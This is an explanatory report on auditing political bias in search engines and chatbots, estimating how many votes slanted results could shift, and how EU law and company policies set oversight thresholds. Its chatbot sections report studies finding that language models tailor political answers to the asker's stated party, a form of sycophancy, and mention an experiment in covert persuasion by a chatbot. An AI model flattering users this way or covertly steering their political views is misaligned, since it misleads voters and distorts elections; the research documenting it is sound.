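The available-sources baseline separates the bias a ranking adds from the bias already in what people have published. Kulshrestha and colleagues define ranking bias as the bias of the ranked list minus the average bias of all the relevant items, which is what users would see if the order were random. They measured it for 25 political queries on Twitter in December 2015. The matching tweets leaned Democratic on average, and Twitter's ranking changed the size of the lean and sometimes its direction. Tweets about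 each party's most popular candidate leaned towards the other party, and the ranking reduced this lean for the Democrat and increased it for the Republican. An audit of the final results alone could not have shown these effects.

A problem with this baseline is that a side can increase its "neutral" share just by publishing more. A demand baseline instead gives a larger share to the more popular side. Robert Epstein appealed to demand in the Los Angeles Times' *This psychologist claims Google search results unfairly steer voters to the left*, arguing that the right-wing site Breitbart deserved more prominence on Google because it had so much traffic.

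Google gave the newspaper a different standard, saying that it ranks news by timeliness, relevance and authoritativeness. If the outlets it considers authoritative are mostly left of centre, it could apply that standard perfectly and still fail a test of equal treatment. Much of the argument about bias in search is about which of these standards is right, and data cannot settle that.

### What audits of search have found

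Makhortykh and colleagues collected 305,901 search results between June and November 2024. Roughly half of the news sources leaned left, and 15% to 35% leaned right. Fox News was the only right-leaning outlet among the ten that appeared most often. In the monthly searches on Bing, left-leaning outlets made up an estimated 61% of news sources for queries about Democrats and 53% for queries about Republicans.

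That is a clear tilt to the left by the standard of equal treatment. But the audit did not measure which relevant articles the search engines could have shown, so we cannot tell from it how much of the tilt comes from the ranking and how much from the American press. It also did not measure whether the articles favoured a candidate.

*Algorithmic Misjudgement in Google Search Results* (2024) reports that earlier audits offer little support for "filter bubbles", in which a search engine shows people mostly what they already agree with. The review describes work by Trielli and Diakopoulos, who found that Google returned very similar mainstream results even when Democrats and Republicans typed different queries.

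Automated browsers can only approximate what people see. Robertson, Green and colleagues (2022), in *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search*, recorded the results real users saw. Ronald Robertson had been Epstein's co-author on the original ranking experiments. His team recruited 276 volunteers around the 2018 election and 459 around the 2020 election, and gave them a browser extension that saved their Google results. The researchers scored each news site from −1, if only Democrats shared it on Twitter, to 1, if only Republicans did. They then compared strong Republicans with strong Democrats.

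| Gap between strong Republicans and strong Democrats | 2018 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| News that Google showed them | 0.062 | 0.037 |
| Google results they followed | 0.106 | 0.096 |
| All the news they visited | 0.206 | 0.134 |

The 2020 gap in what Google showed was only a little larger than the difference between the scores of The Washington Post and The New York Times. People's own choices were consistently more partisan than their search results. *Search engine effects on news consumption* (2022) similarly found that news sites drew a more politically mixed audience through Google than they did otherwise.

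These findings are good evidence that Google was not sorting people by party at the time, but they don't show that its results were neutral. If a search engine gave every voter the same heavily slanted page, the gap between the parties would be zero. Robertson and colleagues warn that a score of zero on their scale does not mean neutral, so the scale cannot show how far the whole page leans.

There is much less evidence about autocomplete. Gezici and colleagues mention earlier work by Chelaru and co-workers, who scored the sentiment of suggested queries on controversial topics. This is better than arguing over a handful of searches, as people did in 2016, but sentiment is not the same as political slant, because "Clinton indictment" and "Trump indictment" are equally negative and help opposite sides. Auditors also have to choose where to stop typing, which changed Google's suggestions for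 Clinton.

### Chatbots during the 2024 election

A chatbot has no fixed list of results to score, so auditors ask it many questions and analyze the answers. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) used 573 questions, each asked in 22 ways, for more than 12,000 prompts in total. The study sent most of these prompts to 12 models almost every day from late July to 12 November 2024.

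When asked which candidate was most "honest", "corrupt" and so on, the models often declined to choose. When they did choose, they tended to link Donald Trump with "divisive", "corrupt" and "charismatic", and Kamala Harris with "compassionate" and "honorable". They linked "competent" and "trustworthy" with the two candidates about equally. Whether this is a tilt again depends on the baseline. An even split on every adjective would treat the candidates equally, but it would be inaccurate if one really was more divisive.

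The daily record also showed changes that a single audit would miss. On 3 September, answers from several Claude and GPT models shifted and did not shift back, and the researchers could not match this to any known update. The same thing happened on 24 September. On 23 September, Claude 3.5 Sonnet predicted that exit polls would show a "net unfavorable rating" for Harris. A day later it wrote of "the challenges she faces in public perception". The change is mild, and nothing suggests anyone intended to help Harris, but it shows that the wording of political answers can change mid-campaign without a public explanation.

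The same model also gave similar facts with different emphasis depending on who seemed to be asking. When the question about healthcare began with "I am a Republican", it listed lower costs among Republican priorities. When the user identified as a Democrat, it described the Republican position as "market-based solutions".

### Left-leaning until a conservative asks

Audits of language models often find a left-liberal lean, according to *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), though the results vary with the topic, model and prompt wording. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, tested how much the lean depends on who is asking. They gave six models three sets of political questions, including 500 survey items that divide Democrats and Republicans.

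When the models had no information about the asker, their answers were closer to those of Democrats on 70–77% of the 500 items. The figure fell to 14–43% when the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican and rose to 85–93% when the asker claimed to be a progressive Democrat. Introducing the asker as a university researcher made little difference.

Törnberg and Schimmel think the models were already assuming a left-leaning questioner. In a follow-up, they asked the models which answer the questioner wanted to hear. When the prompt gave no identity, the models picked the Democratic answer 75% of the time. The researchers acknowledge that a model's report of its own reasoning is weak evidence. The prompt is also ambiguous, because "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" could lead a model to answer as a conservative would. Under either reading, the usual audit score is not a fixed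 property of the model.

A chatbot that agrees with everyone mostly confirms existing views, so it moves few votes from one party to the other. Undecided voters have no party to declare, so they may get the default answers, which lean left in these multiple-choice tests. But such tests are a poor guide to normal conversation, and Aldahoul and colleagues detected no shift in opinion when people chatted with left-leaning or right-leaning models that behaved naturally.

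### The companies' own tests

AI companies also publish measurements of political bias, and they have commercial and political reasons to want good scores. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic was highlighting its model's neutrality while the Trump administration campaigned against "woke AI".

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of requests. The two requests in each pair are for help on the same topic, but from opposite political perspectives, and another model judges whether the replies are equally helpful, detailed and well supported. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 scored 96%, two Claude models scored 95% and 94%, GPT-5 scored 89%, and Llama 4 scored 66%.

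The judge was itself a Claude model, but this is probably less of a problem than it sounds, since GPT-5 agreed with its verdicts on even-handedness 92% of the time, while human graders in a similar exercise reached only 85% agreement. The larger problem is that the models ran under different conditions. Claude had its standard hidden instructions, including one to be even-handed, while GPT-5 and Gemini had none. Anthropic acknowledges that such instructions can make an appreciable difference. The gap between Claude and GPT-5 may therefore be a poor guide to the products people use.

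Anthropic's test gives a high score to a model that argues both sides equally well on request. A model can do that and still give mostly Democratic answers when asked for its own view, so a high score is compatible with the left lean in the questionnaires. A model that flatters every user could also score well, because it would help both sides equally.

For *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), OpenAI wrote about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five versions per topic ranging from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. An AI grader marked answers down for five faults, including amplifying the user's slant, stating political opinions as the model's own and leaving out one side. GPT-5 scored about 30% better than earlier models. Emotionally charged liberal questions biased the answers more than emotionally charged conservative ones did.

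OpenAI also applied the method to a sample of real traffic and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses show signs of political bias. Most of ChatGPT's responses have nothing to do with politics, so this figure understates how often the political ones are biased. If about 0.5% of responses were political, similar to the share of American conversations with Claude that touch on elections or voting, as many as 2% of those could be biased. That is still low, but it is 200 times the published figure, and only OpenAI has the data to calculate the actual rate.

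The test also left out answers that use web search, because separate systems choose the sources. When someone asks about a current campaign, the choice of sources may matter more than anything else in the answer. All of these scores are for 2025 models, which the companies have since replaced.

### Epstein's monitoring panel

Epstein has tried to solve the access problem by recording what companies show real voters. The Outline's *Meet the man trying to catch Google search at its worst* compares the idea to Nielsen's television ratings, which rely on meters in people's homes. Panel members let his organization collect what appears on their screens, including search results and YouTube recommendations that would otherwise leave no public record. His team rates the material for political bias and compares what different groups received.

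The project began with more than 13,000 election-related searches in 2016 and, according to the Los Angeles Times, added 47,300 in 2018 from dozens of undecided voters in three California congressional districts. By May 2024, Epstein told a Texas Senate committee, the panel had over 14,500 registered voters in all 50 states and had preserved more than 90 million items. He testified that Google was sending liberally biased search results to liberals, moderates and conservatives in Texas, that YouTube recommended liberally biased videos to Texan voters at twice the rate expected by chance, and that Democrats were getting reminders to register to vote at two and a half times the rate of Republicans. (He also infers large numbers of shifted votes from such data, which takes several further assumptions.)

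The method has an advantage over automated browsers because it captures personalised pages, but its findings are hard to assess. A few dozen voters cannot represent three districts, and even a panel of 14,500 can mislead if the people who join differ from those who don't. For example, if Google showed the reminders more often to young people or in particular states, and the panel's Democrats were younger or lived in different places than its Republicans, a large gap between the parties could appear without any political targeting. Ruling that out would require comparing Democrats and Republicans of similar ages in the same places.

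A second difficulty is how the search results were rated for bias. The Outline noted that Epstein's paper on the 2016 searches did not explain how he decided that a result favoured Clinton, and that the findings had not been peer reviewed. In 2018, the main difference was that Google mostly showed mainstream outlets such as The New York Times, while Yahoo and Bing more often showed sites like Breitbart. Safiya Noble, who studies bias in search engines, objected in the Los Angeles Times to the idea that a search engine should balance professional newsrooms with "disinformation sites". Google's chief executive told Congress that the company had looked into Epstein's work and found the method flawed.

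"Twice the rate expected by chance" is also unclear without a baseline. If chance meant an even split between liberal and conservative videos, twice that rate would be 100%. If it meant a third each for liberal, neutral and conservative videos, it would be 67%. If it meant the mix of videos available on YouTube, the figure would depend on that mix.

Epstein's Texas result may not conflict with Robertson's. Robertson and colleagues found that people of both parties saw similar news on Google, mostly from mainstream national outlets whose scores leaned slightly Democratic. Someone who considers those outlets liberal could describe the same data as liberal bias shown to everyone.

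Epstein credits his monitoring with changing Google's behaviour. He testified that its results had become steadily less biased in the six months after he announced the national system in November 2023. He could be right, but the news also changed a lot over those months, and there was no comparison group. A stronger test would let independent researchers rate the saved pages without knowing when they appeared or which company produced them.

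### What stays out of view

Each method leaves something out. Automated browsers with no history cannot show how a search engine uses ten years of someone's searches. Cen and colleagues had to study models through the interfaces companies sell to programmers, because chatbot websites limited the number of questions and made it hard to switch off personalisation. The chatbots most people use have extra instructions and filters, so they can answer differently from the models studied.

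Companies' own experiments are also mostly invisible to outsiders. A search engine can test two rankings on millions of people and measure what they click, but an outsider who receives one version cannot tell that it is part of a test. Outsiders also cannot see the pages that Google considered but ranked too low for anyone to find, which they would need to calculate the available-sources baseline. Kulshrestha and colleagues could calculate it only because they could collect the tweets themselves.

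Researchers can also lose access to data. Robertson and colleagues used Google's records of user activity to measure clicks in 2018, but Google had changed the system by 2020 and they had to build a replacement. Publishing the ranking code would not solve the problem, as Epstein points out, because the results also depend on the user, the place and the time. Regulators should decide whether researchers have a legal right to companies' data.

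Without such access, researchers have to save the pages as they appear. Makhortykh and colleagues searched daily in the last two weeks of the 2024 campaign, but their system failed from 27 to 29 October, so their record lacks those three days.

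## From an experimental shift to votes

If an audit showed that a search engine or chatbot favoured one candidate, the number of votes shifted would still depend on how many undecided voters used the product to read about the election, how far it moved them, and how much of that movement lasted until they voted. In 2015, Epstein and Robertson published a formula for converting an experimental shift into votes, and Epstein later told the US Senate that Google had shifted more than 2.6 million votes in 2016. The formula works for the simple case it describes, but a total in the millions requires assumptions that the experiments do not support.

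### The 2015 formula

The formula gives W, the largest winning margin that biased rankings could overturn:

W = i × u × VMP

Here i is the share of voters with internet access, u is the share of those voters who are undecided, and VMP is the relative increase in the favoured candidate's supporters. In an example from Epstein and Robertson, 80% of voters are online, 10% of those are undecided, and VMP is 25%. For 1,000 voters and two candidates who start level, the steps are:

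1. 1,000 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 80 voters are online and undecided.
2. Of these, 40 prefer candidate A and 40 prefer candidate B.
3. A 25% increase takes A from 40 to 50, and B drops to 30.
4. A now leads by 20 votes, which is 2% of all voters.

The formula gives the same answer, since 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.02. A starts with half of the undecided voters, so A's gain is only half of i × u × VMP. But each vote that moves from B to A changes the margin by two votes, so the margin changes by the full i × u × VMP.

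Only 10 of the 80 undecided voters switched. If VMP were the share of voters who can be swayed, as the paper describes it, 20 would have switched and A would lead by 40 votes.

From any other starting point, the formula fails. If only 24 of the 80 had preferred A, a 25% increase would be 6 votes, and the margin would change by 1.2 points instead of 2. A version that uses the percentage-point shift works from any starting split between two candidates:

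Change in margin = 2 × i × u × shift

Epstein and Robertson say that with three candidates, W is 75% to 100% of its two-candidate value. That range is right if the favoured candidate starts with half of the undecided vote, but candidates in their Indian experiment started with about a third on average. The VMP there was 10.6%, so the range implies that the margin among undecided voters changes by about 8 to 10.6 points. The actual gain was 3.6 points, which changes the lead over one rival by at most 7.2 points, and only if every vote came from that rival.

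As a share of all votes, the effect of biased search rankings in the paper's example is 1%, which is not much more than the effect of Fox News. DellaVigna and Kaplan estimated that the arrival of Fox News in local television markets shifted 0.4% to 0.7% of votes to conservative candidates. The paper calls this small compared with the effect of search rankings, but it is comparing a share of all votes with VMP, which covers only people in an experiment.

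### What the formula leaves out

Epstein and Robertson call their assumptions "fairly conservative". But the formula treats every undecided voter with an internet connection as someone who searched for the candidates, saw results as slanted as those in the experiment, and voted immediately. A fuller version has more terms:

Change in margin = 2 × reach × undecided share × experimental shift × tilt × persistence × share left after opposing influences

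**Reach** is the share of voters who use the product to learn about the election, which is smaller than the share who are online.

**Tilt** is the slant of the real product as a fraction of the slant in the experiment. If a balanced page gives each side 50% of the weight and a fully slanted page gives one side 100%, a page that gives one side 65% has a tilt of 0.3. Multiplying the experimental shift by 0.3 assumes that a milder slant has a proportionally smaller effect, and nobody has established that it does. In the Delft ranking experiment, a moderate slant produced only about a quarter of the gap in attitudes that an extreme slant did.

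**Persistence** is the share of the shift that remains on election day. In the chatbot experiments, 60% of one shift remained after three weeks and about 15% of another remained after 5 to 10 months, so the timing of the exposure matters a lot. In *The “opinion matching effect” (OME)*, Epstein, Huang and colleagues (2024) studied biased quizzes that tell people which candidate suits them. They have no evidence that the effect lasts, and suggest that people who take a quiz on election day or the day before are the most likely to be influenced.

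**Opposing influences** are everything else voters see before they vote. *What would happen if Twitter sent consequential messages* argues that no campaign can counteract a bias in the platform itself. A campaign cannot change Google's rankings, but it can reach the same voters through advertisements, debates and news coverage. Different products may also lean in different directions.

These terms overlap. If researchers measure persistence over several weeks of ordinary life, their figure already includes the effect of whatever else participants saw, so discounting it again for opposing influences would count that effect twice.

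The undecided share and persistence also have to refer to the same date. *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)* says that as many as 60% of voters may be undecided six months before an election. Using that figure instead of 10% makes the result six times as large, but then the shift has to last six months.

### A worked example

Most Americans do not deliberately use AI for help with an election. In a survey of 2,140 adults in late September 2026, AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) found that 21% had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or an issue on the ballot. If 10% of voters are undecided, and the same share of them use AI this way, 2.1% of all voters would consult AI while undecided.

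Suppose AI answers moved these people by 3.6 points, as much as slanted rankings moved Indian voters, and that every vote the favoured candidate gained came from one rival.

2 × 0.21 × 0.10 × 3.6 = 0.15 points of margin

The table repeats the calculation with the larger shift from the American online experiment, and then with illustrative values of 0.3 for both tilt and persistence. None of the figures are discounted for opposing influences.

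| Experimental shift | Tilt | Persistence | Change in margin | Change in the lead if 150 million people vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 points (India) | 1 | 1 | 0.15 points | 227,000 votes |
| 18.6 points (US online) | 1 | 1 | 0.78 points | 1,170,000 votes |
| 3.6 points (India) | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.014 points | 20,000 votes |
| 18.6 points (US online) | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.07 points | 105,000 votes |

The number of people who change their vote is half the change in the lead, so in the third row it is about 10,000.

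Reach could be higher or lower than 21%. Some people read AI summaries on search pages without setting out to use AI, and they may not have counted this in the survey. But only 10% told AP-NORC that they had used or planned to use AI to decide whom to vote for, and using that figure would cut every result by more than half. Ordinary search reaches far more people. In the 2015 online experiment, 86% of participants said they had used a search engine to learn about candidates. With that reach, the result in the first row would be 0.62 points, although people who take online surveys probably search more than most voters.

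Even 0.014 points could decide an election, though very rarely. In 2000, George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes out of about 6 million, a margin of 0.009 points. According to the 2015 paper, about a quarter of national elections worldwide have margins under 3%, but 3% is more than 200 times 0.014 points.

### Claims of millions of votes

Epstein's figure for 2016 comes from a paper he put online in 2017. Kruzel (2019) describes his method in *Donald Trump wrong on Google manipulating election results*, an article for the fact-checking site PolitiFact. Epstein's team recruited 95 people, 21 of them undecided, and recorded their election searches over the last 25 days of the campaign. Online crowd workers rated the search results for bias and, on average, rated them as favouring Hillary Clinton. Epstein estimated that this bias had shifted between 2.6 million and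 10.4 million votes.

In August 2019, Donald Trump tweeted that Google had manipulated up to 16 million votes. Clinton replied that the study "was based on 21 undecided voters", according to *EPSTEIN TWEETSTORM August 20, 2019* (2019), a page on the website of Epstein's institute, AIBRT. Trump's upper figure was wrong, and Clinton's objection does not address the main problems. Epstein's team used the volunteers to record what Google showed them, not to measure how search results change votes, so it matters little how many were undecided.

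How the team measured tilt was a bigger weakness. Ryan Singel of Stanford told Kruzel that the team had not defined bias and had just asked strangers whether the results looked biased. The team also discarded Gmail users' results, which were less biased than the rest, because it suspected Google had recognised these volunteers and sent them neutral pages. If that suspicion was wrong, the team overstated the average tilt by discarding good evidence that many Google users saw little bias.

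The step from search results to votes is even less clear. Nicholas Diakopoulos, who studies algorithms and the media at Northwestern University, said the paper did not give enough information to show how Epstein made the estimate.

About 137 million people voted in 2016. If 10% of them were undecided, a net 19% of that group would have had to switch to Clinton to move 2.6 million votes, which is almost exactly the shift in the American online experiment. A total of 2.6 million is therefore possible if every undecided voter searched on Google, saw results as slanted as the experiment's, kept the new preference until election day, and knew as little about Clinton and Trump as about Julia Gillard and Tony Abbott. If we use the Indian shift instead and keep the other assumptions, the total drops to about 490,000. A larger pool of undecided voters would raise it.

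Epstein told Kruzel, "I have never said that Google deliberately manipulated the 2016 election." But in his 2023 testimony, he said that Google shifted the votes "using subliminal techniques", which is hard to read as describing an accident. Google said it had never re-ranked results to manipulate political sentiment. An accidental tilt moves as many votes as a deliberate one of the same size.

Two years after that election, Epstein made a similar estimate for three California congressional districts that Democrats had just won. The Los Angeles Times reported his projection that Google's results had persuaded 35,455 undecided voters to choose a Democrat. Roughly 900,000 people voted in those races, so about 4% of all voters would have had to switch, or about 40% of undecided voters if 10% were undecided. That is more than twice the shift in the American online experiment. Ramesh Srinivasan,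 who studies technology and politics at UCLA, questioned how many undecided voters use Google to help them choose.

In Senate testimony, Epstein warned that Google alone could shift between 6.4 million and 25.5 million votes in 2024 if nobody monitored it. If 150 million people vote and 10% are undecided, winning over every undecided voter would shift at most 15 million votes. Reaching the upper figure would require a much larger undecided share, such as one measured months before the election, and a shift in people's preferences that lasts until they vote.

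The calculation in *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)* is more transparent. It correctly halves a VMP of 39% to get a shift of 19.5 points, applies that to the 10% of 150 million voters assumed to be undecided, and concludes that biased answer boxes could move 2.9 million votes. The arithmetic is sound, but it assumes full reach, a tilt as strong as the experiment's and no fading. If reach is 21% and tilt and persistence are each 0.3, the estimate falls to about 55,000 votes. Even this lower estimate uses the shift measured for candidates whom participants did not know.

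Epstein has also claimed, in an article on HackerNoon, that Google's search engine was already deciding "upwards of 25 percent" of elections. This resembles the share of national elections with margins under 3%. If 80% of voters are online and 10% of those are undecided, the 2015 formula requires a VMP of 37.5% to overturn a 3-point margin, which is close to the American figure and far above the Indian one. A close result also does not show that a search engine decided the election. A tilt in search results changes the winner only if it favours the candidate who would otherwise have lost. If tilts were unrelated to who was ahead, they would favour that candidate in only about half of these elections.

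### Does repetition make up the difference?

The best argument for larger totals is that voters search many times. Almost all of the experiments by Epstein's group exposed people to slanted material only once, so their results may underestimate the effect of months of exposure.

Epstein, Newland and Tang (2025) tested this with 1,488 Americans in *The “multiple exposure effect” (MEE)*. In the most realistic of their three experiments, people who were undecided in the 2016 presidential election searched for information about Clinton and Trump on the mock search engine. Some searched once and others three times, with results slanted the same way each time. In the other two experiments, people who knew almost nothing about two Australian candidates either read three batches of simulated tweets or asked a simulated Alexa three rounds of questions.

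The paper reports only relative increases, but readers can work out the vote counts from these and the significance tests. In the repeated-search group, for example, the number of people supporting the favoured candidate rose from 84 of 176 to 96, then 101, then 103.

| Simulated platform | Candidates | Shift after one exposure | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Clinton and Trump | 6.8 points | 9.7 | 10.8 |
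| Twitter | Scott Morrison and Bill Shorten | 25.5 points | 31.7 | 35.4 |
| Alexa | Scott Morrison and Bill Shorten | 33.3 points | 42.1 | 45.6 |

These results support two of Epstein's claims. One search moved people by more than 6 points, a larger shift than the Indian experiment found, even when they rated their familiarity with the candidates at about 8 out of 10. Repetition also increased the shift on all three platforms.

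However, each exposure added less than the one before. Epstein and colleagues call the effect additive, but three searches with equal effects would have produced a shift of about 20 points, nearly twice the actual figure. The third search added only two votes. At that rate of decline, further searches would take the total to about 12 points, though three measurements are too few to fit a curve. Two-thirds of the results in the third search were also repeats, so new material might have kept the shift growing for longer.

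If every undecided voter in 2016 had seen results as slanted as the experiment's, and the resulting 10.8-point shift had lasted until they voted, Clinton would have gained about 1.5 million votes, well short of 2.6 million.

Repetition also makes a slant easier to notice, at least on some platforms. In an earlier experiment that Epstein and colleagues describe, 4.9% of people suspected bias after one answer from the simulated Alexa, and 40.7% did after six. Noticing a slant did not protect people in the ranking experiments, but it could lead them to stop using a product.

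None of this shows what happens when weeks pass between searches. Participants completed all three exposures in a single session, and Epstein and colleagues write that their findings give "no insights" into how long the effects last. If the effects fade, that could limit the total shift. Suppose each search moves people by 3.6 points, and half of the accumulated shift fades before the next search. The total would be 3.6 points after the first search, 5.4 after the second and 6.3 after the third, and would level off at 7.2.

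Limit = shift per search / (1 − share kept until the next search)

If people keep 90% of the shift between searches, the limit is 36 points instead. Repetition could therefore double the effect or multiply it by ten, depending on how much of the shift people keep, which nobody has measured for search rankings. The model also probably overstates the effect, because it assumes that later searches are as powerful as the first, and the Google experiment suggests they are not.

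Field evidence so far does not show large accumulated effects. Eight weeks of covert persuasion by a chatbot barely moved opinion, although it rarely had a chance to raise the subject.

### What happened to other nudges

Research on nudges suggests that publication bias can make published effects look much larger than they are. In *The effectiveness of nudging*, Mertens, Herberz and colleagues (2022) pooled more than 200 studies and found an average effect of d = 0.43, which would shift a choice that starts at 50% by about 21 percentage points. When Maier and colleagues corrected the same data for publication bias, they estimated an effect of 0.04, or about 2 points, with an interval from 0 to 0.14.

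Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos (2022) avoided much of this problem in *RCTs to Scale* by obtaining the complete records of two American "nudge units", teams that test small changes to letters, forms and emails for government agencies. The records covered 126 trials and 23 million people, including trials that had failed. On average, the nudges raised the share of people who did what the agency wanted by 1.4 percentage points. The average for similar trials published in academic journals was 8.7 points.

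DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the sixfold gap to selective publication, made worse by small samples, and most of the rest to differences between the nudges themselves. Because the gap mainly reflects which studies journals published, it doesn't show that any published effect will shrink to a sixth of its size outside the laboratory, which would turn the Indian 3.6 points into 0.6.

Selective publication is a good reason to distrust the small San Diego experiments, but a weaker one to distrust the much larger American online experiment or the Indian one, which the researchers published even though its effect was much smaller. The effects in those two experiments may still be smaller in real elections, but mainly because of reach, tilt and persistence, which the worked example already includes. Dividing by six as well would probably discount for some of the same things twice.

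The government trials also show that a small effect can be real. Their average effect of 1.4 points was clearly distinguishable from zero because the trials included so many people.

### Shifts too small to detect

An experiment can miss a real effect because it has too few participants. Its minimum detectable effect is the smallest true shift that it would usually find, and researchers normally take "usually" to mean four times out of five, or 80% power. For two equal groups and a vote share near 50%, the number of people needed in each group is approximately

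n = 7.85 × 0.5 / shift²

The shift is expressed as a proportion, so one percentage point is 0.01. The 0.5 reflects the random variation in two groups' votes, and the 7.85 comes from requiring 80% power and the usual 5% significance threshold.

| True shift in vote share | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 10 points | about 390 |
| 3.6 points | about 3,000 |
| 1 point | about 39,000 |
| 0.1 points | about 3.9 million |

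Detecting a shift one-tenth as large takes 100 times as many people. In the worked example with tilt and persistence both at 0.3, the Indian figure gives a change of 0.014 points in the margin, or 0.007 points in vote share. Detecting that change in the whole electorate would take about 850 million people per group, more than twice the population of the United States.

Researchers can reduce these sample sizes by asking people beforehand how they plan to vote. If those answers correlated at 0.9 with the final votes, a study would need only about a fifth as many people, which is still about 750,000 per group for a shift of 0.1 points. Studying only undecided people who use the product helps more, because the rest of the electorate no longer dilutes the effect. In the same example, those people shift by 0.32 points, which a study could detect with about 370,000 per group, even without asking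 beforehand how they plan to vote.

A null result from an experiment with a few thousand people is therefore almost no evidence against shifts of this size. Researchers cannot detect them from opinion polls or election results either. The AP-NORC survey had a margin of error of 2.9 points, and nobody knows what the vote would have been without the tilt.

Claims of millions of shifted votes are much easier to test. Moving 2.6 million of the 137 million votes in 2016 would be a shift of 1.9 points, which an experiment could detect with about 11,000 people per group. Researchers would need to give a random half of the participants neutral results throughout a campaign, leave the other half's results alone, and ask everyone afterwards how they voted. The Facebook deactivation experiment in 2020 had nearly 20,000 participants, so a study of this size is feasible.

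## What measured threshold should bring in oversight

A biased search engine or chatbot could decide a close election without its effect showing up in the polls or the vote count, so regulators who wait for proof of harm may never act. They have to decide in advance which measurement should trigger oversight. European Union law already has triggers based on how many people use a service, what its maker intends it to do, or what the underlying model can do. But neither these laws nor the main company policies specify how large a shift in opinions or votes is too large.

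### Number of users: the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms, puts its strictest duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission announced in *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* that ChatGPT had joined this group, based on user numbers OpenAI declared. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with these duties, which include assessing and reducing the service's "systemic risks", including negative effects on elections. The strictest duties now apply to 28 services, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*.

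The Commission classed ChatGPT as a search engine because it can search the web. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) point out that its 159.1 million search users in the EU are only some of its users. ChatGPT also answers many questions without searching. It is unclear whether the new duties cover those answers, but Vermeulen and Lemoine think they might if the chat function counts as a system related to the search function.

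The same law covers Google's AI Overviews because they are part of Google Search, which the Commission designated in 2023. A writing assistant in an email program is neither a search engine nor a place where people publish content, so these duties probably don't apply to it, however many people use it.

The DSA also gives researchers rights that could fill some gaps in outside audits. Vetted researchers can request a company's data to study systemic risks, and other researchers, including those at nonprofits, can collect the service's publicly accessible data. Vermeulen and Lemoine report that the nonprofit AlgorithmWatch is already using vetted access to study whether AI Overviews take readers away from news sites. Researchers might use a similar request to learn which pages a search engine considered for a political query but ranked too low for anyone to find.

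The 45 million threshold is easy to apply, but it measures a service's size, not its influence. Once a service passes it, the company assesses its own risks, and the law sets no level of tilt or lost votes at which the company must act.

### Technique and intent: the AI Act

The EU's AI Act bans some kinds of manipulation outright. Germany's regulator lists the conditions in Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, and a case must satisfy all of them:

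- someone sells, deploys or uses an AI system;
- the system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques;
- the aim or the effect is to materially distort people's behaviour;
- this causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

The ban can cover distorting effects that a company did not intend, but it fits small suggestions badly. An AI summary or query suggestion is in plain view, so a court may not consider it subliminal, and an accidental slant is not "purposefully" manipulative. It is also unclear whether a changed vote counts as significant harm, and the Act gives no figure for "materially" or "significant". The European Partnership for Democracy (EPD), a network of pro-democracy groups, complains in *Prohibited Artificial Intelligence Practices under the AI Act* that the Commission's guidelines on the ban lack concrete examples about elections.

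The Act also has a "high-risk" category for systems that companies may sell only after a risk assessment. It includes AI systems "intended to be used" to influence an election or how people vote. EPD's *Intentionality Unlocked* describes how the Commission's draft guidelines interpret that phrase strictly. A system must be "directed towards electoral influence, not merely be incidentally capable of it", regardless of whether it succeeds. The draft excludes general recommender systems, but acknowledges that they can influence political opinions. It also excludes general chatbots with adequate safeguards, such as refusing to give voting advice. EPD thinks a chatbot without such safeguards could fall into the category, but finds the wording unclear.

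The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* gives as examples of the category tools that target political advertisements, chatbots that campaign for a candidate, and quizzes that match voters with parties, like the ones Epstein's group tested. It excludes a tool that drafts slogans for party staff to review. The category would therefore include a quiz even if it changed nobody's mind, but not a search engine that accidentally shifted thousands of votes.

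These rules do not apply yet. They were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*. That law took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). EPD expects the final guidelines by the end of 2026.

### Model capability: the code of practice and company policies

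Companies that make the most capable general-purpose models have separate duties under the AI Act, which they can meet by following a voluntary code of practice. The Commission can enforce these duties from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

The code's appendix, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists four risks that every signatory must assess: harmful manipulation, biological and similar weapons, cyberattacks, and loss of control over a model. It describes harmful manipulation as the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" in large populations or high-stakes decision-makers, and gives special weight to influence that people "cannot reasonably detect". This description is closer to the problem of small suggestions than anything in the AI Act's rules on elections. But "strategic" seems to exclude an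 accidental lean in a model's suggestions, and the code covers AI models, not the ranking systems of search engines.

Under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), each company must define measurable risk tiers for manipulation, including at least one that its model has not reached. The company chooses the measure and the numbers. It can also report its overall estimate of the risk in words, such as "moderate".

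Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has an "exploratory" threshold for manipulation. A model reaches it if it can "systematically and substantially" change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, and severe harm could reasonably result. The company calls research on this risk "nascent" and does not say how many points of change would count as substantial. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a Substack review, criticizes the whole framework for relying on internal judgment with little outside accountability.

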